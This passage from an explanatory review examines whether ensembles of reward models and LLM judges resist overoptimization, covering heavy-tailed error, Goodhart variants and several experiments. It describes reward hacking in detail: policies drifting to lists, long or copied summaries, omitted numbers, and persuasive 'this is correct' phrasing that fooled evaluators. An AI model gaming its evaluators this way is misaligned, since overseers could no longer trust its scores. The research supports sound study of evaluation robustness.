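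That assumption seems reasonable for ordinary answers, which differ a lot in quality. It is less safe after optimization, when most answers could be polished and differ mainly in how well they exploit a shared bias. The strongest common pattern might then be the bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt, which brings in outside evidence after all.

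### Checking the judges against something else

An anchor is an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key, human ratings or a judge kept out of the ensemble. A perfect anchor would settle the question, because subtracting it from the scores leaves only the judges' constants and errors. Even a few reliable labels can help decide between explanations. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proposes correcting for a suspected bias only when the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted labels. In groups of answers where the bias was real, this method applied the correction 22% of the time with five labels and 59% of the time with 40.

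Most anchors are imperfect, though. If an anchor measures q + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ², then subtracting it from judge j's score leaves e_j − η instead of e_j. The same η appears in every judge's apparent error, so it looks like an error the judges share. It raises the apparent variance of the mean error by τ² but doesn't change the disagreement between judges.

Afrin and Shihab demonstrate the effect of a noisy anchor with four simulated judges, each with error variance s² = 1 and a correlation of r = 0.5 between their errors. The true variance of the mean error is 0.625, but measured against an anchor with noise variance τ² = 1, it was 1.626. Noise of that size would also raise the apparent correlation from 0.5 to 0.75 and lower the apparent effective number of judges from 1.6 to 1.23. Audits that check judges against noisy labels can therefore make the judges' errors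 look more correlated than they are.

Two anchors can remove this distortion. Subtracting the first leaves e_j − η₁, and subtracting the second leaves e_j − η₂. If the anchors' noise terms, η₁ and η₂, are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they drop out of the covariance between these residuals, leaving the judges' true error covariance. In the simulation, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.004 of the true value at every noise level.

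An anchor that shares the judges' bias creates the opposite problem. If the anchor also overrates long answers, subtracting it removes the error that the audit is meant to detect, and the panel looks safer than it is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, simulated a method that assumes one anchor's error is uncorrelated with the judges' shared error and uses that anchor to check a second. The second anchor's true correlation with the shared error was 0.5. The method estimated this correctly when its assumption held, but when the trusted anchor's own correlation rose to 0.6, the estimate for the second fell to zero, wrongly indicating that the second anchor was clean.

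Sunkavalli's alternative uses at least two judges and two anchors to estimate the contamination of both anchors, without assuming that either anchor is clean. It assumes that the judges share a single error, that they are all equally sensitive to it, and that they are all equally sensitive to quality. The two real panels were three people who rated 431 stories and six language models from different providers that graded 499 questions. Both failed a preliminary test of that assumption. Sunkavalli still ran the estimator on the six models, using artificial anchors with contamination set at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The method also counts a bias as quality if it affects every judge and every anchor equally, for the same reason that the scores alone couldn't reveal shared error.

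Using reward models from different families as anchors doesn't guarantee independence. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models as anchors for eight candidate answers per prompt. On maths problems, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42, and they ranked a correct answer first for 73% and 66% of the problems with at least one correct candidate. On open-ended prompts, where there is no answer key and anchors are most needed, the correlation was −0.21. The estimated loss of quality from trusting the ensemble on those prompts was 4.0 according to one anchor and 7.3 according to the other.

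### A test with five reward models

Afrin and Shihab used school maths word problems with known answers, from the GSM8K collection, to avoid relying on a learned anchor. A small language model with 360 million parameters produced 32 candidate answers per problem. The five judges were reward models from three families, and three of the judges were versions of the same older model. The researchers tested all 31 possible panels on the same candidates, so a larger panel couldn't look better just because it included a better judge. They kept 120 problems for the final test and made all adjustments on other problems.

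Averaging all five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The evidence that averaging reduces overstatement is much stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

The five-judge mean chose a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, while a perfect selector could have done so for about 37%. The single judge that had looked best on the earlier problems did so for 7.5%, and *CARE* for 9.2%. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the judges' error covariance all reached 10.8%. The gap between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem out of 120, so none of the more complicated rules clearly beat the mean on quality. None of them clearly reduced overstatement further, either.

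This is a narrow test. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, and its wrong answers may look quite different from a stronger model's. The search stopped at 32 candidates, far fewer than the 1,000 in the worked example. Judges might also share more errors on open-ended questions, where they reward style as well as correctness, than on problems with one right answer.

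An earlier audit by the same researchers used a held-out reward model as the anchor. A panel of four judges had an effective number of judges of about 1.5. With 32 candidates, overstatement was 33% to 46% lower than with one judge, but the loss of quality was only 10% to 16% lower. Each row of the audit used a single panel, so the differences may partly reflect which judges were on the panel. Noise in the anchor could also have lowered the effective number.

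In a separate pilot, Afrin and Shihab tested whether disagreement between judges helps choose training data. They trained one set of models on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and another on random prompts. A held-out judge scored the first set higher by 0.023 on average, but with only three training runs per method, the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, which is consistent with either a useful gain or none.

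Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee for the maths task without assuming sub-Gaussian errors. They scored two candidates per problem, estimated the error variance using two anchors and added a safety margin for the limited sample. With 80 problems, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the safety margin was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size, the bound was no tighter than the largest error or loss that the scoring scale allowed. They calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

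## Do independent errors still cancel when optimization is very strong?

The search bound √(2v log K) assumes that large errors in the mean score are about as rare as in a normal distribution. If they are more common, a strong search will find some of them, and averaging independent judges may remove very little of the error.

An error X is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 is light-tailed and exceeds 10 with a probability of about 10⁻²³. An error with P(X > x) = x⁻² is heavy-tailed. On average, it exceeds 10 in one of every 100 answers and exceeds 100 in one of every 10,000.

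### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty cannot protect against heavy-tailed error. However small a divergence the penalty allows, some policy within that limit gets an arbitrarily high average score with almost no gain in quality.

The proof works by shifting a little probability to the most overrated answers. If the error X satisfies P(X > t) = t⁻², answers overrated by more than a million make up one in 10¹² of the original model's outputs. Suppose a new policy produces them once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Their average error is two million, so the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is roughly p log(p/q) − p, where p = 10⁻⁵ is the new probability of these answers and q = 10⁻¹² is the original one. This comes to 0.00015 nats. If quality is normal with a standard deviation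 of 1, a divergence of D can raise its average by at most √(2D), which is 0.017 here. The same gain in score takes even less divergence if the policy favors rarer answers with larger errors.

This shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality could still rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target.

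When the error e is light-tailed and independent of quality q, average quality rises as the penalty weight β shrinks, and it grows without limit if quality has no ceiling. The KL-penalized solution multiplies an answer's original probability by exp((q + e)/β), which is exp(q/β) · exp(e/β). If e is normal, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality. Average quality is therefore the same as a perfect evaluator would give at that β, although some of the divergence comes from favoring answers with high error. With heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(e/β) is infinite and this solution doesn't exist.

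The same split appears without a KL penalty when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold and raises that threshold. Suppose the score is quality plus error, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 20 most likely has 10 points of each, because a normal variable's log-probability falls with the square of its value, and 10² + 10² is less than 20². If errors larger than t instead occur with probability t⁻², an answer that scores 20 most likely has ordinary quality and an error of about 20, since errors that large occur once in 400 answers. With these errors, the average quality of the surviving answers returns to that of the original model as the threshold rises.

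A different penalty can penalize rare, extreme outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, so a huge ratio on a rare answer adds little to it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio. In the example above, the ratio for the overrated answers is ten million and the average ratio is about 101, so the order-2 Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats.

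Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty limits the rise in score when the probability of an error larger than t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws. Even within this class, a limit on the score doesn't guarantee quality. The score gain from best-of-n for these errors grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Normal errors have θ = 2, so their bound grows like the square root of log n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 candidates multiplies this term by 1.3 for normal errors and by 2.8 when θ = 0.5.

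### What reward models look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the scores of the other, smaller model also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy could gain far more with far less divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences,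 and the experiment measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

If errors are light-tailed, the fall in the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments still needs explaining. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre answers between −1 and 1. As the score threshold rises, average quality approaches 1, because selection favours the top of that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but they are right that quality stops improving however strong the selection.

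### When error depends on quality

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that this line of work assumed error was independent of quality in order to study regressional Goodhart and show that optimization can fail even under that assumption.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mostly make the same assumption and ask how well a score tracks quality among the highest-scoring options. If the score's overall correlation with quality is 0.99 and errors are normally distributed, their approximation suggests that the score remains informative until selection is stricter than about one in 50 billion. If errors instead follow a power law, their rough guide is that choosing from less than the top 14% may already do harm.

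Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and distinguish four outcomes of ever-stronger selection:

- No Goodhart: the score stays correlated with quality, and quality goes to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but quality still goes to its maximum.
- Weak: quality stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: quality goes to its minimum.

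When quality and error are jointly normal, each extra point on a high score threshold changes average quality by about

(Var(q) + Cov(q, e)) / (Var(q) + Var(e) + 2Cov(q, e)).

If quality and error are independent, their covariance is zero and this expression reduces to the ratio for independent normal errors. If quality varies more than error, the expression is positive for any possible covariance, so quality still rises with the score and dependence changes only the rate. If error varies more, dependence can make quality fall as the score rises. For example, with variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected quality by 0.25. Light tails alone therefore don't rule out a falling gold score.

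Dependence matters even more in their heavy-tailed example. Quality is never negative and averages 1, and low-quality outputs tend to have larger errors. If the error exceeds a large t with probability t⁻ᵃ, average quality above a high threshold m is about m⁻ᵃ. At m = 100 that is 0.0001 for a = 2 and 0.000001 for a = 3. Quality falls further with the lighter tail (a = 3) because an error of a given size comes from even worse outputs. With independent errors, the result would be weak Goodhart, where quality stops improving but does not collapse.

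Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse only these two forms of dependence, so their results don't show how common each outcome is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which average quality falls without limit. In this case, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst options.

### What an ensemble does to the tail

None of these papers works out how an ensemble changes the tail of the error distribution, but standard results give the answer for independent power-law errors. Suppose k judges have independent errors with mean zero, and each error exceeds a large t with probability t⁻ᵃ, where a > 1.

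The smallest error exceeds t only when all k errors do. This happens with probability (t⁻ᵃ)ᵏ = t⁻ᵏᵃ, so the tail exponent rises from a to ka.

The mean exceeds t when the sum exceeds kt. When a sum of power-law errors is very large, usually one error is huge and the others are ordinary, so P(sum > x) is approximately k · P(X > x). Therefore

P(mean > t) ≈ k(kt)⁻ᵃ = k¹⁻ᵃ t⁻ᵃ.

Averaging k judges divides the probability of a large error by kᵃ⁻¹ but leaves the tail exponent at a. With five judges and a = 2, large errors become five times rarer. As a approaches 1, this benefit disappears.

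The table uses a = 2, k = 5 and t = 10. The third column adds a 0.001 chance of an error that makes all five judges overrate the same answer by more than 10. The last column assumes that independent errors are as likely to be negative as positive.

| Rule | Overrates by more than 10 | With the shared error added | Underrates by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Mean of five | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
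| Median of five | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Minimum of five | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 3 about once in 700 answers, while the mean of five independent errors of this kind exceeds 3 about once in 100 billion. Independent light-tailed errors like these cancel even far into the tail, but independent power-law errors mostly do not, unless the aggregation rule ignores a single extreme score.

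The difference is just as large when measured by search size. With light-tailed errors, five independent judges have the same bound at 10¹⁵ candidates as one judge has at 1,000. With a = 2, the mean of five judges reaches that single judge's level of extreme error at 5,000 candidates, while the minimum doesn't reach it until 10¹⁵. The shared error removes nearly all of that advantage, because a search through 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of finding one that fools all five judges.

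The drawback of using the minimum is that it underrates 5% of answers by more than 10 points (last column). Underrating good answers matters little when a search contains many of them, but more when it contains only one. The median rarely overrates or underrates an answer by a large amount when errors are independent.

### Scores with a ceiling

A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 9 points, so its errors have no power-law tail. In an average of five such judges, one judge can raise the result by at most 1.8 points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but may discard real information. For instance, a trading program whose penalty for losses is capped receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

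When scores have a ceiling, the danger depends on how often bad answers reach it. If one answer in 10,000 gets an undeserved 10, a policy that produces only such answers has a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Once every answer scores 10, the judge's scores no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Independent judges still help, and at the top score, taking the mean of their scores is as strict as taking the minimum, because an average of 10 requires a 10 from every judge.

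Bounded scores don't prevent overoptimization in practice. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled reward-model scores from 0 to 1 and used best-of-n to pick the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 answers to each maths or multiple-choice question. As the number of answers grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the score kept rising.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" in another sense, to describe prompts where many answers score near the maximum. This crowding near the maximum varied widely across 500 prompts. Their method estimates the crowding for each prompt and favours high scores less strongly on prompts with more of it. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 and often gives 10s would produce the same crowding.

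### Three kinds of independence

People who argue for ensembles often conflate three claims: that judges' errors are uncorrelated on ordinary outputs, that they are independent in the tail, and that they stay independent on outputs selected by an optimizer. The first doesn't imply either of the others.

Suppose five judges have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, plus a 0.001 chance on each answer of a shared error that raises all their scores by 5 points. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.02, and the effective number of judges is 4.6. But when one judge overrates an answer by more than 4 points, any other judge has an 81% chance of doing the same. An audit of 500 ordinary answers has a 61% chance of containing no shared error.

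Even if errors are independent in the tail, this describes only the original model's outputs. If a kind of answer makes up one in 10¹² of those outputs, no sample will include it, but training can make it common. A policy that produces only that kind of answer has a divergence of about 28 nats from the original model. At the penalty weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in some runs, the penalty is 0.28 points of reward. If every judge overrates such an answer by more than that, the penalty won't keep the policy away from it.

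Some evidence suggests that optimization changes the tail of a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. When they trained a policy to exploit one such model under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the model's scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. This doesn't show that the tail is heavy in the strict sense, since an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one but doesn't count as heavy.

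A second reward model that wasn't used in training gave the policy's outputs higher scores at first and lower ones later, so it didn't share all of the first model's errors. But training didn't reward the policy for exploiting the second model's errors. If both models had been in the ensemble, training would have favoured outputs that both overrated. In experiments with ensembles, some reward models came to give high scores to the same bad outputs during training.

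## Have ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization in experiments?

In most published experiments, an ensemble of reward models produces better outputs than one of its members alone and allows more optimization before quality starts to fall. Two groups tested whether an ensemble can prevent that decline entirely in 2023 and reached different conclusions, probably because one used simulated preferences and the other mostly used human ones.

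### An early warning about shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where its members are wrong. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model pretrained to predict text. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, then trained the whole network on people's comparisons of summaries. Each member learned from its own random half of the comparisons.

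Reward models trained on comparisons that the ensemble's members disagreed about were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The researchers selected 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each time taking the one with the most disagreement out of 16 random candidates. If disagreement shows what the models have yet to learn, labels for these comparisons should have improved accuracy more than labels for random ones.

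Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, which let them measure every error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement among ensemble members and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

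Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too alike because all of them came from the same pretrained model. Ensembles had worked well elsewhere, but mostly with networks trained from scratch. Gleave and Irving didn't optimize a policy against their ensemble, so they didn't test whether combining the members' scores would reduce overoptimization.

### Strong protection with simulated preferences

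In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization, using the set-up of Gao and colleagues. The gold evaluator, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions in place of human raters. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

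Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Most of the experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

In the best-of-n tests, the search covered up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8.4 nats. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The mean didn't lead to any with clean labels either, but with flipped labels its gold score peaked and then fell.

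The abstract reports an improvement of up to 70%, while the body of the paper reports about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. These percentages compare the final gold score with the average for single reward models. They are hard to interpret because they depend on the score's zero point, which is arbitrary when the score is trained on preferences.

With flipped labels and 12,500 candidates, the gold evaluator scored the variance penalty's choice above a single reward model's choice 58.2% of the time. This win rate was 58.3% for the minimum and 57.8% for the mean, so the mean did almost as well at that point even though it was already overoptimizing. With larger reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate rose to 73.8% for the variance penalty and 72.3% for the mean.

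In a harder test, reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. The ensembles also stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

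Changes in the ensemble members' disagreement during training help explain these results. With flipped labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty. Maximizing the mean evidently moved the policy toward answers that some members overrated and others didn't. The variance penalty removed much of the reward for such answers.

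The experiments also suggest that a developer who picks a single reward model by its validation results could easily pick a vulnerable one, which is a practical reason to use an ensemble. In one set of five reward models, the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons didn't overoptimize, while others with a better loss did.

However, the sample answers to one prompt show that a higher gold score didn't guarantee a correct answer, though a single prompt proves little. The prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided the repetition, but they placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from downtown.

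### Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google directly tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. They could build ensembles of five reward models from either a single pretraining run or five different ones.

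For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences. For the third, writing summaries that agree with a news article, they learned from examples labelled by whether one text supports another.

The 25 reward models for a task performed similarly on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed clearly when used to pick the best of 64 summaries. By their own scores, the largest models improved the output by an average of 2.21 points. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other pretraining runs. So models with the same pretraining shared some of the errors that the selection had exploited, which made the gain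 look larger when they scored each other's choices.

Larger reward models didn't close the gap. Reward models from other pretraining runs measured 80% of the gain at the smallest size and 74% at the middle size.

The table shows how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat a summary from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Size of each reward model | One model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
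|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, an ensemble of five reward models from separate fine-tuning runs beat a single model by 2 points, and an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs beat it by 4.7. The second kind of ensemble takes far more compute, since a developer has to pretrain five language models instead of one. A larger single model is sometimes the better choice. Five models with 220 million parameters each, or 1.1 billion in total, did worse than one model with 770 million. However, five 770-million-parameter models nearly matched a single model with 3 billion.

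The gains on the assistant task were smaller. With the largest reward models and 32 candidates, the win rates were 77.9% for a single model, 80.5% for an ensemble from five fine-tuning runs and 81.6% for an ensemble from five pretraining runs.

Eisenstein and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning to rough convergence at several KL penalty weights. A lower weight means stronger optimization. The next table shows the evaluator's average score on the assistant task, again using the mean for the ensembles.

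| Reward models used in training | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 220 million parameters | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| One, 770 million parameters | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Five, same pretraining | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Five, different pretraining | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

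With small reward models, quality eventually fell in all three cases, but later and much less for the ensemble from five pretraining runs. With medium-sized reward models, only the single model overoptimized within this range. The difference between the two kinds of ensemble was large where overoptimization was severe and small elsewhere.

Lowering the penalty weight hurt scores more on the Reddit task. With the small reward models, reducing the weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82 for the ensemble with different pretraining and from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model.

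### Errors that every member rewarded

A policy can score better with an evaluator and still exploit the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore looked for ways the trained policies' outputs had drifted far from both the original policy's outputs and the preference data. They found several that the ensemble didn't prevent, even when its members came from five different pretraining runs.

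On the assistant task, the policy began answering in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five members, each used alone, produced about the same share. Raters showed no obvious preference for lists, so the reward models had probably learned to reward something that tends to accompany them.

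The policy's Reddit summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the training data, but those were still much shorter than the policy's. The policy also copied more of the original post, doubling the overlap in characters, although the preference data favoured copying only slightly.

Training for factual accuracy had the opposite effect on length. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whichever ensemble member the policy trained against. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to score well because it avoids numerical errors. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and pretraining their members differently added little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy.

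These measurements describe style, so they don't prove that each change made the outputs worse. Some questions are best answered with a list. But a jump from 8% to 50% is hard to justify when lists won no more often than they lost in the data, and a summary without the numbers may omit what the reader needed.

The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree when two answers are close in quality, not when an answer is far from anything in the training data. Optimization pushes the policy toward these unfamiliar answers, and all the members can extrapolate the same pattern to them.

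Disagreement between reward models can grow and still be too small to prevent overoptimization. Suppose people slightly prefer the longer of two short summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every ten extra words. For a summary with 100 extra words, the mean rises by 10 points, but the standard deviation is only 0.7. Subtracting the standard deviation removes 7% of the undeserved reward, and taking the minimum removes 10%. A penalty of λ times the variance grows with the square of the extra length, so adding words would eventually lower the score. With λ = 0.5, however, the score keeps rising until the summary is 2,000 words too long.

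### Why the two groups reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO too if a small KL penalty is added. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The source of diversity can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, because they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which was the less effective kind of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

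The labels are a better explanation. In the simulated set-up, the gold evaluator both produced the labels and scored the results, so if it scored lists higher, adding lists counted as a real improvement. The proxies' errors could come only from limited data, limited model size, imperfect training and flipped labels. Random flips have no consistent direction, and different training runs probably respond to them differently. The ensemble members therefore disagree on the resulting errors, which allows a variance penalty to work. Human raters' habits are more consistent, and every reward model trained on the same raters' labels can learn them.

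Shared errors would also explain why the aggregation rule mattered in one study and hardly in the other, because taking the minimum or penalizing variance helps little when the members make the same error. With flipped labels, optimizing the mean led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty didn't. In the Google experiments, the differences between rules were small, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse.

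The choice of evaluator affected the Google results too. The larger reward model that judged most of the experiments was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may have shared the ensemble's errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't seen this data, to compare the outputs. Its comparisons also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. Coste and colleagues had no such outside evaluator, so they could have missed similar failures.

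The two groups also traced the effect of stronger optimization differently. Coste and colleagues followed the gold score during a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained a separate policy at each penalty weight. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current divergence. The longer 10,000-step runs make this a less likely explanation for the good results in the simulated setting. Neither group varied all these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment.

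### Would a larger ensemble solve the problem?

In the simulated experiments, adding a fourth member noticeably improved results, but a fifth usually added little. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that looks more encouraging. Under what the paper calls mild assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the result of training and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the gap would take four times as many models.

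Their analysis rests on a formula that also shows where shared error enters. The KL-penalized solution for a reward r multiplies each answer's original probability by

w = exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over the original model's answers. Average quality q therefore changes from E[q] to E[qw]. Since w averages 1, the change is

E[qw] − E[q] = Cov(q, w).

Optimization improves quality only if the answers it favours were better than average to begin with.

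In a very large ensemble, the only error left in the mean score is the shared error c, so w depends on q + c. The policy reaches the ideal only if c is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Suppose 98% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a quality of 0, and 1% are good, with a quality of 2. The last 1% are neatly formatted filler with a quality of −1, which every reward model overrates by 4 points. With β = 0.5 and an infinitely large ensemble, the filler grows to 73% of the answers and average quality falls from 0.01 to −0.53. Without the shared error, average quality would rise to 0.71. The convergence result is compatible with the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because it doesn't apply to an error that all the members keep making.

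### Newer models and reasoning tasks

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of a reward-model ensemble on a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The closest experiments use much smaller models, often on school maths problems, where an answer key provides the true score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested five judges and found a modest benefit from averaging their scores, but it searched through only 32 answers, far too few to show what happens under strong optimization.

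Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used a larger policy, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. They first trained three versions of it on general preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to preferences without a separate reward model. They used penalty weights of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher weight is meant to keep the policy closer to the original model. They then trained each version on maths problems from GSM8K, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

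The researchers report that the most cautious starting point, the highest weight, led to the most reward hacking. They measured the damage by adding up the periods when the reward had grown more than accuracy relative to their starting values. The total was 31.1 for the lowest weight, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. Disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

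There are good reasons to doubt the result. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so their perfect rank correlation can't be as statistically significant as the paper claims. The damage measure is also fragile, because it divides reward and accuracy by their starting values and ignores negative gaps. In the run with the lowest weight, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because the first accuracy reading was zero, which would make every later correct answer look like an enormous improvement. If so, the measure could show hardly any damage in that run whatever the policy did, so its low damage score may be an artefact.

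The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a higher DPO weight narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But entropy, a measure of that range, was nearly the same for all three policies (0.81 to 0.82). The proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with the weight, the opposite of what they set out to prove. The experiment also can't show whether the ensemble helped, because every run used the same three-member ensemble and none used a single reward model.

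Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a more direct test in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without the answer key. They asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the answer key.

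When training continued much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and to repeat its final answer many times. The evaluator tended to output "Yes" for such solutions even when they were wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse occurred. The policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Models from four different developers probably differ more than five pretraining runs of one design, but they still shared weaknesses that the policy could exploit.

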